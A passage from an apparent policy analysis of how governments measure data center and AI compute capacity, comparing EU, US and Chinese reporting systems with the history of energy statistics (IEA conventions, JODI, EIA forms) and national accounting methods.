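The study's bigger weakness is that all its power data were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues built the training signal from a published model of AI power use and wrote the inference model themselves. If real inference is more cyclical than they assumed, false alarms would be more common. They also note that their method detects any regular cycle, so other equipment with a similar cycle would trigger it too. Gargiulo and Kulp's results make it more likely that the signal exists in real chips, but neither study measured a working data center.

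Even a perfect detector would reveal only that a training run was happening and how long it lasted. An outsider would still need the number of chips and their utilization to estimate the run's total compute, and each adds error.

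## What official surveys and registers collect

A government can order a data center's operator to report the center's size, which should be more accurate than counting cooling fans in satellite images. The EU has done this since 2024, and the US plans to start in 2027. Both ask mainly about electricity. China's official statistics measure computing speed instead.

| System | What it counts | One entry covers | Status |
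|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center database | Rated power of IT equipment, energy use | A data center of 500 kW or more | Yearly since 2024 |
| US Form EIA-872 | Energy use and site characteristics | A data center of 1 MW or more | Proposed, to start in 2027 |
| US large-load registry | Large grid customers | A customer of 50 MW or more | Approved |
| US Form 861 | Electricity sold to data centers | A utility | Change ordered by a December 2026 law |
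| China's compute statistics | Peak speed at FP32 | Machine rooms, added up nationally | Quarterly |

### The EU database

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report. The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due each May 15. Each report covers the previous calendar year.

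Installed IT power demand is the sum of the nominal power of all servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. If nominal power means the maximum on the datasheet, an eight-chip H100 server counts as 10.2 kW. An operator that can't determine the installed figure may instead report the rated IT load, which is the largest IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support.

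The rated power of the equipment installed in a data hall can differ greatly from the IT load the hall was built for. If a colocation company builds a hall for 10 MW of IT load and its tenants have so far brought in equipment rated at 4 MW, the hall's entry could be either figure. The installed figure could also be the higher one, because servers rarely draw their maximum power and an operator may fit equipment rated at 12 MW into a 10 MW hall. Operators must state which measure they used, so officials can separate the two, but a national total that adds them together would combine installed equipment with the capacity to house it.

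The regulation also has sites report their average capacity over the year. If a site starts the year with 20 MW installed and adds 80 MW on October 1, it reports about 40 MW, although it ended the year with 100 MW. The average suits comparisons with annual energy use, but it understates the capacity of fast-growing AI sites. The reporting delay widens the gap. If a company's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, its capacity on the May deadline is more than double the average it reports.

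A data center can be one building or a group of buildings. On a campus with more than one data center, the operator of each reports separately. The regulation does not fully settle whether a campus like Abilene, with eight similar buildings, is one data center or eight. Total reported capacity would be the same either way, but a rule that applied to entries above 500 MW would cover Abilene only if the campus counted as one data center.

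#### Missing answers

The regulation let operators omit 11 indicators from the first round of reports if they couldn't measure them for technical reasons. These included the site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment, which are both needed to calculate PUE.

Colocation companies had a longer grace period. In the first two rounds, those that couldn't get data on server and storage capacity from all their tenants could report partial figures and estimate the share of floor area those figures covered. Dietrich and Rahkonen found a response rate of under 5% at two such companies, which suggests that some of these figures covered very little. The reports due in May 2026 were the first without either allowance, so they are a better baseline than the first two rounds.

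None of the regulation's six articles requires an outside audit. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least 10 years, so an inspector could reconstruct a figure later. The measurement rules follow a European standard, so honest operators should at least be measuring the same thing.

The Commission collected this data to prepare the A-to-G rating scheme it adopted in September 2026. The scheme is a delegated act, so it takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within two months. Either can extend that period by another two months, to about January 2027.

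The scheme may also make the database's figures harder to compare over time. The 2024 regulation measures IT energy at the UPS, while the July 2026 draft of the scheme measured it at the rack, so a site's PUE could rise without any change in its equipment.

### The American pilots and Form EIA-872

The US government has never had a comprehensive measurement of data center electricity use. The usual figure, 176 terawatt-hours for 2023 or about 4.4% of US consumption, is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that the Congressional Research Service repeats. Estimates for individual uses vary much more. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group ARI, notes that estimates of a language model's energy use per query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. ARI wants Congress to require detailed, standardized reporting.

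In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, announced three pilot studies (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each company to report on at least one of those data centers. The first two pilots used web forms and the third used interviews.

The pilots tested which questions companies could answer, on subjects such as annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, PUE and servers, and were not meant to produce a count. EIA (2026) explained in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that they were voluntary and that their results would not be official statistics. To save time, each respondent got only some of the questions. A total would be a poor estimate for the country anyway, because the 196 companies could decline to answer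 and could each describe as little as one site. EIA also planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a good reason to go slowly with new surveys. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency approval that skipped the usual public comment period. A trade group and a mining company sued in Texas, and EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

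On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey on a new form, EIA-872. The survey would cover every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which summarizes the Federal Register notice. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year, collecting data for 2026.

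EIA's notice doesn't list the survey questions or specify whether companies would have to answer them, the two things that matter most for an AI regulator. EIA had told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots. A voluntary survey would probably miss some of the largest new sites, whose owners have the most to hide from competitors.

EIA expects the 1,400 responses to take 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each, which hints at how much detail the questions require. In that time, a respondent could add up a year of electricity bills and describe a site, but probably could not list the hardware in a large colocation building where tenants own the servers.

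#### Design capacity and installed capacity

The American survey's 1 MW threshold applies to design capacity, while the EU's 500 kW threshold normally applies to installed IT equipment. The EU's fallback measure, rated IT load, is close to design capacity. A new hall designed for 2 MW that holds only 400 kW of servers would be in the American survey but could be left out of the EU database. When sites are full, the EU database covers smaller ones than the American survey does.

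The American and European definitions of a data center also differ slightly in where they draw its boundary. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an American facility as a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that houses IT equipment, along with its backup power and cooling. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a facility. American campuses may therefore appear as single entries more often than European ones, which would make the average American data center look larger even if the buildings were identical.

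### Large loads and utility sales

Grid operators and utilities know about data centers through their electricity use. According to 商傳媒, which draws on the legal news site JD Supra, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern US, including Northern Virginia, to list customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. The body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid has also proposed rules for computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

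A registry like this suits a regulator looking for very large sites. Utilities do the reporting, so a data center can't avoid the list by ignoring a survey. The 50 MW threshold is low enough to include any campus near the size of those in Epoch AI's rankings. But the registry lists electricity customers, so it might miss a site that generates all its own power, as the Shackelford County campus may do at first. A developer might also keep a site off the list by splitting it into several connections below 50 MW, unless the registry combines them.

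The other change comes from the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The act is mostly about permits and who pays for grid upgrades, but 商傳媒 reports that it also directs EIA to revise Form 861, a yearly survey of electric utilities, to include computing loads. This fits the Senate's version of the bill. A fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the Senate wanted each utility to list its sales to data centers as a separate item.

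Form EIA-861 would be a useful check on Form EIA-872. The electricity that utilities sell to data centers, plus what the sites generate themselves, should roughly equal what the sites report using. If the utilities' figure were much higher, Form EIA-872 would be missing sites or the sites would be underreporting their use.

The two forms may not cover the same buildings, though. According to EconoTimes, the act's cost rules cover cryptocurrency mines as well as AI data centers. If Form 861 uses the same category, its total can't be compared directly with the 176 terawatt-hour estimate, which excludes cryptocurrency.

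### Who may see the answers

Companies treat the size and electricity use of their sites as commercial secrets, so both the EU and the US promise them some confidentiality. The two promises differ in a way that matters for regulation.

Under the EU regulation, the Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see the entries for data centers on its territory. They must keep these entries confidential and publish only totals for each country and for the EU. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the office may use the entries to look for undeclared training runs. The underlying EU directive also requires data centers to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets.

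American rules are stricter. EIA would collect the survey answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, and Voltgrid News reports that EIA would publish them only in aggregate. The act allows an agency to use identifiable answers only for statistics, and it explicitly forbids using them for regulation or law enforcement. An employee who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer can go to prison. So if Congress required every site above 1 GW to register, EIA couldn't tell the regulator which sites had reported more than 1 GW.

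Publishing only totals also hides the largest sites most. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total if one respondent accounts for most of it, because readers could otherwise work out that respondent's answer. A table may therefore omit the figure for a state with one giant AI campus and a few small server rooms, even if it includes a state with a hundred ordinary data centers.

This secrecy is defensible because companies have less reason to misstate their answers if nobody can use them for enforcement, and a statistical agency that passed answers to a regulator might get worse answers from everyone. The drawback is that a regulator needs its own register, though it could check that register against EIA's totals. If the survey found 30 GW of design capacity in large data centers and the regulator's register listed 20 GW, the register would be incomplete.

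Form 861 may reveal more than the confidential survey, because EIA already publishes most of the form's data by utility name. If it did the same for sales to data centers, the figure for a small rural utility with one large data center customer would effectively reveal that customer's electricity use.

### China's count of computing speed

China's statistics come closest to what an AI regulator wants. They report the combined peak speed of all chips each quarter, converted to FP32 and expressed in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). Officials physically inspect at least a tenth of machine rooms, a check that neither the EU regulation nor EIA's proposal includes.

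Inspecting a tenth of the rooms is useful for estimating how accurate the national total is, but much less useful for catching any one operator. If 5% of all rooms had false figures and officials inspected 100 rooms at random, they would almost certainly find at least one false entry. An operator with a single false entry would still have a 90% chance of escaping detection in that round.

Measuring at FP32 causes more trouble because AI chips gain most of their speed at shorter number formats. One EFLOPS at FP32 takes about 14,900 H100s or about 6,100 MI300Xs. An operator that replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s would raise its official capacity by 19%, from 0.67 to 0.80 EFLOPS, while its FP8 speed rose 2.5 times. The count also includes ordinary processors, so a total can grow without any new AI chips.

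The published figures don't all seem to use the same number format. China's National Data Administration put the country's capacity at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of "intelligent" (AI) computing. The industry ministry then gave 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for June 2025. AI capacity surely didn't grow almost ninefold in six months, so the second figure was probably in FP16, at which an MI300X is 8 times as fast as at FP32 and an H100 is 15 times as fast. Most of the apparent growth would then come from the change of format.

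Peak speed also doesn't measure how much the chips are used. A machine room full of unrented chips adds as much to the total as an identical room that trains models around the clock, and an inspector counting chips would confirm both figures.

### One site in each system

A hypothetical site shows how little these systems overlap. It has room for 100 MW of IT equipment and holds equipment rated at 60 MW, including 41,400 H100s. The equipment draws 70% of its rated power on average, the site's PUE is 1.3, and all its electricity comes from the grid.

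| System | Figure for this site |
|---|---|
| EU database, normal measure | 60 MW |
| EU database, fallback measure | 100 MW |
| US large-load registry, if it lists the full connection | 130 MW |
| Energy surveys | 478 GWh a year, of which 368 GWh for IT |
| China's method (FP32) | 2.8 EFLOPS |
| Revoked US order, if counted in FP8 | 82 EFLOPS, against a threshold of 100 |

The first five figures are all correct, but an official with any one of them couldn't calculate the sixth without knowing which chips the site used. For example, a site with 60 MW of IT equipment could hold anywhere from 31,000 to 85,000 H100-equivalents, based on the range Epoch AI estimated for Google's Omaha buildings that opened between April 2024 and June 2026. The order's threshold was about 50,500 H100s at FP8, so the official couldn't tell from the power figure alone whether the site had to report.

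Unlike a chip count, the energy figures show how heavily a site was used. An official with the EU's entries can divide the 368 GWh by what 60 MW of equipment would use in a year at full power, and find that the site ran at 70% of its rated draw. A figure of 10% would suggest that most of the chips were idle or not yet installed. The percentage could help someone check whether a company had slowed its research, though it wouldn't separate training from serving customers.

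The EU database has no field for AI chips. Its closest fields are server and storage capacity, which many colocation operators struggle to fill in. Its three types of data center are based on who owns and manages the equipment, not on what the equipment does, so a bank's data center and an AI developer's could have identical entries. Form EIA-872 might include questions about chips, but EIA's notice doesn't list the questions.

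Asking for the number of chips of each model would fix much of this at little cost. EIA values the time spent on its whole survey at about $1.16 million a year, or roughly $830 per response. A megawatt of AI capacity costs tens of millions of dollars to build, so another question would add very little to the costs of even the smallest AI site in the survey.

Colocation companies often can't list their tenants' hardware, so it would probably be easier to ask the chips' owners. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could cover most of it with a few forms, each listing chips by model and address. The regulator could then check the forms against the data center operators' electricity reports, since a site can't run 100,000 H100s on 20 MW.

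## How energy statisticians made unlike fuels and plants comparable

Energy statisticians had to compare unlike energy sources decades before anyone counted AI chips. Producers measure coal in tonnes, gas in cubic meters and electricity in kilowatt-hours, and a tonne of the best coal gives a third more heat than a tonne of ordinary coal. Governments still wanted a single national total, and since the 1970s some have had international obligations that depend on it.

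### From the oil shocks to common questionnaires

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, a year after an Arab oil embargo. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports, according to the IEA's *Energy Balances of OECD Countries* (2011). Like a compute threshold, this obligation depends on what is counted. If fuel sold to ships on international voyages counted as an export, Spain's net oil imports in 1999, and so a 90-day stock, would have been about 8% lower, based on accounts in the *Energy Statistics Manual* (2005) by the IEA and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Statisticians record ships' fuel on a separate line, so anyone can add or remove it.

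The UN's work on common definitions took much longer. In 1976 the UN Statistical Commission, which sets standards for national statisticians, recommended creating a standard classification of energy products. The UN then published technical reports in 1982 and 1987 and a manual for developing countries in 1991, according to the UN Statistics Division's *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics (IRES)*. A 2005 review still found serious gaps in the data and in comparability between countries. The commission set up one group to improve methods and another, led by the IEA, to agree on definitions. In February 2011 the commission adopted IRES, which included the first standard classification of energy products.

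Countries began reporting before the classification was ready. Each year the IEA, Eurostat and the UN Economic Commission for Europe send out five joint questionnaires, on oil, coal, gas, electricity and renewables. The three organisations use the same definitions and units, so a national office can report to all three at once.

Oil traders needed figures more often than once a year. When oil prices swung sharply in the late 1990s, some observers partly blamed poor statistics. Energy ministers raised the problem in 2000, and the next year six international organizations, including the IEA and the oil exporters' group OPEC, launched what became the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI). They asked countries for 42 monthly oil figures, and 55 countries were taking part within six months, according to JODI's *Historical Background*. The first goal was to make the market aware of gaps in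 the data, not to build a database. JODI became permanent in 2003 and now also covers gas.

A short list of questions let JODI start ten years before the UN finished its classification, but it didn't guarantee good data. When the heads of the organizations met in Cancun in 2010, JODI was still asking countries for more complete and better data.

### Published conversion factors

The basic conversion multiplies a quantity of fuel by its calorific value, the heat that one unit gives when it burns:

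Energy = quantity × calorific value

Laboratories measure a fuel's calorific value. Statisticians then often convert it to tonnes of oil equivalent (toe) by dividing by 41.868 gigajoules (GJ), the agreed value of one toe. The table shows the results for a million tonnes each of several fuels, using typical calorific values from the IEA's manual.

| Fuel | Calorific value (GJ per tonne) | Million toe (Mtoe) |
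|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 44.75 | 1.07 |
| Anthracite, top of range | 30.35 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary hard coal, bottom of range | 22.6 | 0.54 |
| Air-dried wood | 16 | 0.38 |
| Freshly cut wood | 8.2 | 0.20 |

Wood's heating value doubles as it dries, so a statistician who assumes the wrong moisture content can make an error as large as forgetting to remove the sparsity speedup from a chip's quoted speed.

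Burning fuel also produces steam, which releases heat if it condenses. A fuel's gross calorific value includes this heat, and its net value leaves it out. The difference is 5–6% of the gross value for coal and oil and about 10% for natural gas. The UN recommends publishing natural gas in gross terms but using net values for balances that combine all fuels, according to JODI's *How to gather relevant data from oil and gas supply chains*. Comparing a published gas figure with a coal figure from a balance would therefore overstate the gas by about 11%.

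*World energy balances* (IEA, 2024) publishes the calorific values it uses for 15 coal products and 23 oil products along with its results, so a reader who disagrees with a factor can reverse the conversion. Publishing the conversion ratios and chip counts would work equally well for H100-equivalents, since anyone could then recalculate the total.

#### A check that chips don't have

Statisticians can also check energy conversion data against physics, because no process can put out more energy than it takes in. Spain's refineries took in 62.44 Mtoe of crude oil in 1999 and produced 62.16 Mtoe of products, a loss of about 0.4%. The IEA accepts a loss of around 0.5% and treats a gain as a sign of bad data.

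Statisticians run a similar check on each fuel by comparing supply with use. They try to keep the gap below 1% for gas and electricity but tolerate 10% for minor products. If they can't explain a gap, they publish it. The IEA is suspicious of a gap of exactly zero because it usually means someone adjusted a figure to make the account balance.

A count of chips could use the supply check, because every chip a manufacturer ships must end up installed, in storage, exported or scrapped. The conversion check doesn't work for computing capacity. Total energy stays the same when coal heat becomes electricity and waste heat, but a FLOP at one precision doesn't equal a fixed number of FLOP at another. An H100 is about 30 times as fast at FP8 as at FP32, while an MI300X is only 16 times as fast. Laboratory measurements can't settle how many FP8 operations equal one FP32 operation, because the answer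 depends on the chip and the job.

### A convention for hydro and nuclear power

Joules can be added together because energy is conserved, but they aren't all equally useful. A power plant that burns fuel turns only about a third of the heat into electricity, while a hydroelectric dam burns no fuel. Statisticians therefore have to decide how much "primary energy", meaning energy as it first becomes usable, a dam supplies.

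The IEA and the UN use the physical energy content method, which counts energy at the first point where it has several practical uses, as IEA's *Understanding and using the energy balance* explains. Wind and falling water have almost no use except to generate electricity, so the electricity is the primary energy. A nuclear reactor produces steam, which could also heat buildings, so the steam's heat is the primary energy. If nobody has measured that heat, the IEA assumes that the plant turned 33% of it into electricity. For geothermal plants, whose steam is usually cooler, it assumes 10%.

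One gigawatt-hour of electricity equals 0.000086 Mtoe, so 100 terawatt-hours equals 8.6 Mtoe. The same electricity has very different primary values:

| Source of 100 TWh | Calculation | Primary energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro, wind or solar panels | 8.6 | 8.6 Mtoe |
| Nuclear | 8.6 ÷ 0.33 | 26 Mtoe |
| Geothermal | 8.6 ÷ 0.10 | 86 Mtoe |
| Hydro, older method | 8.6 ÷ 0.36 | 24 Mtoe |

The older method, partial substitution, gave hydropower the value of the fuel that an ordinary power plant would have burned to make the same electricity. Its advantage was that a country's energy total didn't change when fuel-burning plants replaced lost hydropower. Suppose a dry year cuts hydropower by 10 TWh, and power plants with an efficiency of 36% make up the difference. Under the current method, hydro falls by 0.9 Mtoe and fuel rises by 2.4 Mtoe, so the country appears to use 1.5 Mtoe more energy although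 its people use the same amount of electricity.

The IEA dropped it for three reasons. The comparison with fuel made little sense in countries that get most of their electricity from dams. Statisticians also struggled to establish the right efficiency, because it depends on which plants would have run instead. And the method created energy losses in the accounts that had no physical basis.

#### What the convention does to Spain

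Spain's nuclear plants generated 2.6 times as much electricity as its dams in 1999, but they count for 7.8 times as much primary energy in the IEA's balance. The 33% efficiency assumption itself introduced little error. Eurostat receives steam figures from EU countries, and its total for Spain's nuclear heat is 1% below the IEA's.

The convention has a larger effect on figures for energy independence. It counts nuclear heat as domestic production even though, as the manual points out, most countries with reactors import their fuel. By the IEA's figures, Spain produced 26% of the energy it used. If its nuclear fuel counted as an import, that would fall to 13%. A minister worried about imports could reasonably prefer the second figure, and no measurement would show that either is wrong.

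Agencies that agree on the main conventions can still publish different figures. The IEA's and Eurostat's totals for Spain are within 1% of each other, but Eurostat's figure for the iron and steel industry is about 20% higher, and the whole difference is in coal and its products. The likely cause is blast furnaces, which make iron but also give off a gas that steelworks burn as fuel. Statisticians therefore have to choose how much of the coal to record as used by the industry and how much as turned into another fuel.

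#### Splitting a shared input

Combined heat and power plants raise the same difficulty because they make electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. The IEA's manual assigns the heat as much fuel as a separate boiler would have burned to produce it, and assigns the rest to the electricity. If a plant burns 100 units of fuel to produce 45 units of heat and 30 of electricity, and the comparison boiler is 90% efficient, the heat and the electricity each get 50 units of fuel. With an 80% efficient boiler, the heat gets 56 and the electricity 44.

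Compute that serves two purposes presents a closely similar problem. Anthropic used a simple rule for dividing this shared input when it calculated the share of its research compute that goes to safety, leaving out work that also improves capabilities. An agreed rule wouldn't be truer than another, but companies that used the same one could be compared.

### The American change of 2023

Until 2023, the United States used a version of partial substitution that treated wind, solar and hydropower as if they had used as much energy as an average fossil-fuel power plant. Planners adopted this assumption during the energy crisis of the 1970s, when the aim was to get off oil, according to E&E News' *How a data tweak could rock tomorrow's grid*.

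In September 2023 EIA began counting noncombustible renewables by their electricity output alone, at 3,412 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. EIA's *Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables* (2024) gives two main reasons. The new method matches the UN's recommendations, and comparing renewables with fossil fuels means less as renewables grow and begin to displace one another.

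The Congressional Research Service's *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?* (2024) compares the two methods for 2022 in trillions of Btu, excluding biomass.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 3,845 | 1,484 |
| Hydropower | 2,317 | 894 |
| Solar | 1,870 | 761 |
| Geothermal | 214 | 122 |
| All four | 8,246 | 3,261 |
| Share of primary energy | 9% | 4% |

The new method cut the share of renewables other than biomass by more than half and the national total by about 5%, although nothing changed at any power plant. These sources still generated about 21% of the country's electricity. By the new method, US consumption of renewables, including biomass, passed that of coal in 2023 for the first time since about 1885. By the old method, it had done so in 2019, according to EIA's *How has energy use changed throughout U.S. history?*

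EIA handled the switch well. It recalculated every past year, so the series has no artificial drop in 2023, and it still publishes tables using the old method. Epoch AI or a regulator could do the same when a new reference chip or number format replaces the H100 at FP8.

A rule written in terms of primary energy would have been harder to fix. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could specify the method used in efficiency standards, clean energy standards and tax credits. Otherwise, a revision to the statistics could change who complies with a law.

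The change also left EIA and IEA statistics inconsistent on geothermal power. EIA counts the electricity a plant generates, while the IEA counts the heat it uses. With the IEA's default efficiency of 10%, the same plant supplies ten times as much primary energy in IEA statistics as in EIA's. Geothermal is a tiny part of the US total, which may be why the difference remains.

### Keeping capacity, status and output apart

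Power plants pose some of the same counting problems as data centers, since companies announce them years in advance and they rarely run at full power. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts planned plants, installed equipment and generated electricity separately. Every grid-connected US plant with at least 1 MW of generating capacity must file Form EIA-860 each year.

The operator reports each generator's nameplate capacity, the maximum output in megawatts marked on it. The operator also reports net summer and net winter capacity, the power the generator can supply in each season after meeting the plant's own needs. EIA sets the conditions for these ratings so that operators can't choose favorable ones. For example, a solar plant's net summer capacity is its peak output under a clear sky on June 21, at average temperature and wind speed. Solar operators also report the panels'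 direct-current rating, which is often higher than what the plant can send to the grid.

An AI site's peak chip speed is like a power plant's nameplate capacity. Going from facility power to critical IT load is like going from gross to net power, because both steps subtract the power a site uses to run itself.

#### Status codes

Each generator also has a status code as of December 31.

| Code | Meaning |
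|---|---|
| P | Planned, regulatory approvals not started |
| L | Approvals pending |
| T | Approvals received, not under construction |
| U | Under construction, up to half complete |
| V | Under construction, more than half complete |
| TS | Construction complete, not yet in commercial operation |
| OP | Operating |
| SB | Standby, available but not normally used |
| OA | Out of service, expected back next year |
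| OS | Out of service, not expected back next year |
| RE | Retired |

Two more codes cover plans that a company has postponed indefinitely or canceled. An analyst can add up only the generators coded OP, or also include those under construction, and anyone who includes the same codes will get the same total. Analysts can't reproduce totals this way from what cloud companies call "active power".

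Some of EIA's less obvious reporting rules would be just as useful for data centers. If several companies own a plant together, only the operator files, so the plant isn't counted twice. For a proposed generator, the operator reports the current start date and the original one, which can't change after the first report. Comparing the two shows how late the project is running. EIA also asks whether a site appeared in earlier reports as postponed or canceled.

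A generator coded P may have no permits and may never be built, and EIA relies on the company's own judgment that it will open within five years, or ten for coal and nuclear. But the codes label the weakest plans, which a single total for "pipeline" capacity would not do.

EIA publishes most of this plant by plant. Its proposed data center survey would be much more confidential, so outsiders couldn't follow an individual AI site the way they can follow a gas plant.

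#### Capacity factor

The link between capacity and output is the capacity factor:

Capacity factor = electricity generated ÷ (capacity × hours in the period)

A 100 MW wind farm that generates 350 GWh in a year has a capacity factor of 40%, because it would have generated 876 GWh by running at full power all year. The factor measures output, not running time, so a plant that runs all year at half power has a capacity factor of 50%.

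A plant's capacity factor also depends on which measure of capacity is used. If a gas plant generates 700 GWh in a year, its capacity factor is 80% based on its nameplate capacity of 100 MW and 89% based on its net summer capacity of 90 MW.

Lesser (2025) argues in a think-tank brief that EIA's capacity figures make wind and solar look more useful than they are, and suggests multiplying reported capacity by the capacity factor. The 100 MW wind farm would then appear as 40 MW. Lesser is right that a megawatt of solar panels supplies less energy than a megawatt of nuclear power, and that their sum gives little indication of what the grid can rely on. But the adjusted figure would be a poor replacement. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% would appear as a quarter of its size at every hour, although it can run near full power at noon and supplies nothing after dark, which is the problem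 Lesser complains about. Lesser calls the adjustment "far from complete". Publishing capacity and output separately lets grid planners use whichever figure they need.

The hardware-based formula for training compute works the same way, with utilization in place of the capacity factor. A regulator that collected only the total compute couldn't tell a large, mostly idle cluster from a small, busy one.

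### Who paid

Most of the cost fell on the companies that answer the questions. In an August 2025 Federal Register notice, EIA estimated that its ten electric power surveys take respondents 251,092 hours a year, worth about $23.9 million. That averages about 8.4 hours and $800 for each of the 29,989 respondents, counting a company again for each form it files, and is close to what EIA expects from each data center in its new survey. The total doesn't include the agency's own staff.

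Governments paid for the rest, sometimes reluctantly. According to the IEA's manual, some national statistics offices had lost half their staff while taking on new work on renewables, efficiency and greenhouse gases. Opening energy markets to competition also made the job harder, because a statistician who once got a country's gas or electricity figures from one national utility might now have to survey hundreds of companies, many of which regard the answers as confidential.

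JODI depends on voluntary support. The International Energy Forum, a Riyadh-based organization of producing and consuming countries, has coordinated it since 2005. When JODI (2006) published its manual, about sixty countries were funding the forum's secretariat through voluntary contributions.

Agencies can also end surveys for lack of money or interest. In the same 2025 notice, EIA proposed to stop collecting data on solar panel shipments because it had decided the figures were no longer worth the effort of gathering and publishing.

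## How economic statisticians compare unlike goods

Energy statisticians can always use joules as a common unit. Economic statisticians have no useful physical unit for adding up haircuts, tonnes of steel and hours on a chip, so they add up their value in money. This works as long as everything has a price and a dollar buys the same amount in every year and place, which is often not the case.

### What counts as production

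Most countries follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), a UN manual first published in 1953. Later editions came out in 1968, 1993 and 2008 (Singh, *2025 SNA*, 2024). The UN Economic and Social Council approved a fifth edition without a vote in June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025).

Each edition of the manual sets a production boundary, which defines the activities whose output counts toward gross domestic product (GDP). The boundary includes goods that households make for themselves, such as home-grown vegetables, but excludes most services that people perform for their own household, such as cooking. If a family hires a cook, GDP rises even if the family eats the same meals. Accountants leave out unpaid cooking because nobody sells it, so they would have to guess its value, and the guess would be large enough to hide changes in the rest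 of the economy.

The production boundary changes between editions of the manual, and the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024) lists it among the latest changes. The 2025 edition treats data that a company collects for its own use as an asset the company has produced, so the cost of collecting it adds to GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, started counting software as investment in 1999 (Wasshausen and Moulton, 2006, *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP*).

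The European Commission's list of what counts toward a model's training compute is a production boundary, the line economic statisticians draw between activities they count and those they leave out. Drawing one for compute doesn't require prices, but the Commission would need old records to apply a new boundary to earlier models. If it started counting the compute used for reward models, for example, it could recalculate earlier models' totals only if their developers had recorded that compute separately.

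Accountants also have to divide GDP between countries. They assign production to the country where the producer operates, whoever owns the producer. A draft chapter of the 2025 manual from the UN Statistics Division says this rule is harder to apply to multinational companies and to "factoryless" producers, which design goods and pay others to make them. NVIDIA is a factoryless producer. Counting chips by location is simpler, but it doesn't show who uses them, since a company in one country can rent a cluster in another.

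### Value added

A company's value added is its sales minus the cost of the goods and services it uses up in production. Suppose a landlord charges a cloud company $20 million for space and power, the cloud company charges an AI developer $100 million for computing, and the developer charges its customers $150 million. For simplicity, the landlord buys nothing.

| Company | Sales ($ million) | Purchases ($ million) | Value added ($ million) |
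|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cloud company | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| AI developer | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 270 | 120 | 150 |

Adding up sales counts the landlord's rent three times. Total value added is $150 million, the amount the customers paid, and would not change if the three companies merged.

A similar subtraction works for megawatts:

Net capacity = capacity owned + capacity rented from others − capacity rented to others

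Galaxy owns 526 MW at Helios and rents it all to CoreWeave, so Galaxy's net capacity there is zero. If CoreWeave rents it all to an AI developer, CoreWeave's net capacity is also zero and the developer's is 526 MW. The total stays at 526 MW however many companies are involved, as long as they all measure capacity at the same boundary. If CoreWeave reported 800 MW of gross power coming in and 526 MW of IT load going out, the total would be 274 MW too high.

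National accountants look for such errors with supply and use tables (van de Ven 2022), which compare supply with use for every product in the economy, as energy statisticians do for energy. A regulator could likewise check that the capacity companies report renting out equals the capacity customers report renting.

The cloud company's servers don't appear among its purchases in the table above, because accountants treat machines that last for years as investment. GDP therefore counts a server when the cloud company buys it and again, gradually, in the price of the computing the company sells. Net domestic product removes the second count by subtracting wear and obsolescence.

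#### Following computers from the factory

BEA used a related calculation, called the commodity-flow method, to estimate how much American businesses spent on computers. For 1984 it started with $36.0 billion of factory shipments, added $3.8 billion of imports, and subtracted $11.2 billion of exports, $2.0 billion of equipment that went into other computers and $1.1 billion that dealers added to their stocks. Smaller adjustments and government purchases brought the result to $22.9 billion.

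The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) then found that it had mishandled one category of imports and one of exports, as it explained in the March 1986 issue of its *Survey of Current Business*. The corrections added $5.4 billion, or 24%. A national count of chips could go wrong in the same way, because AI chips cross borders loose, on boards and inside servers.

### The price of computing power

To compare output between years, statisticians divide spending by a price index. They usually build the index by tracking the price of the same model from month to month, but this fails when a better model replaces it. Until 1985, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis avoided the problem by assuming that computer prices never changed.

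In December 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted a price index for computers that it had developed with IBM. The index was hedonic, a term that Andrew Court, a car industry economist, used in the 1930s because he was estimating the value of the enjoyment people got from faster, roomier cars. The hedonic method estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, then uses those estimates to work out what a new model would have cost a year earlier.

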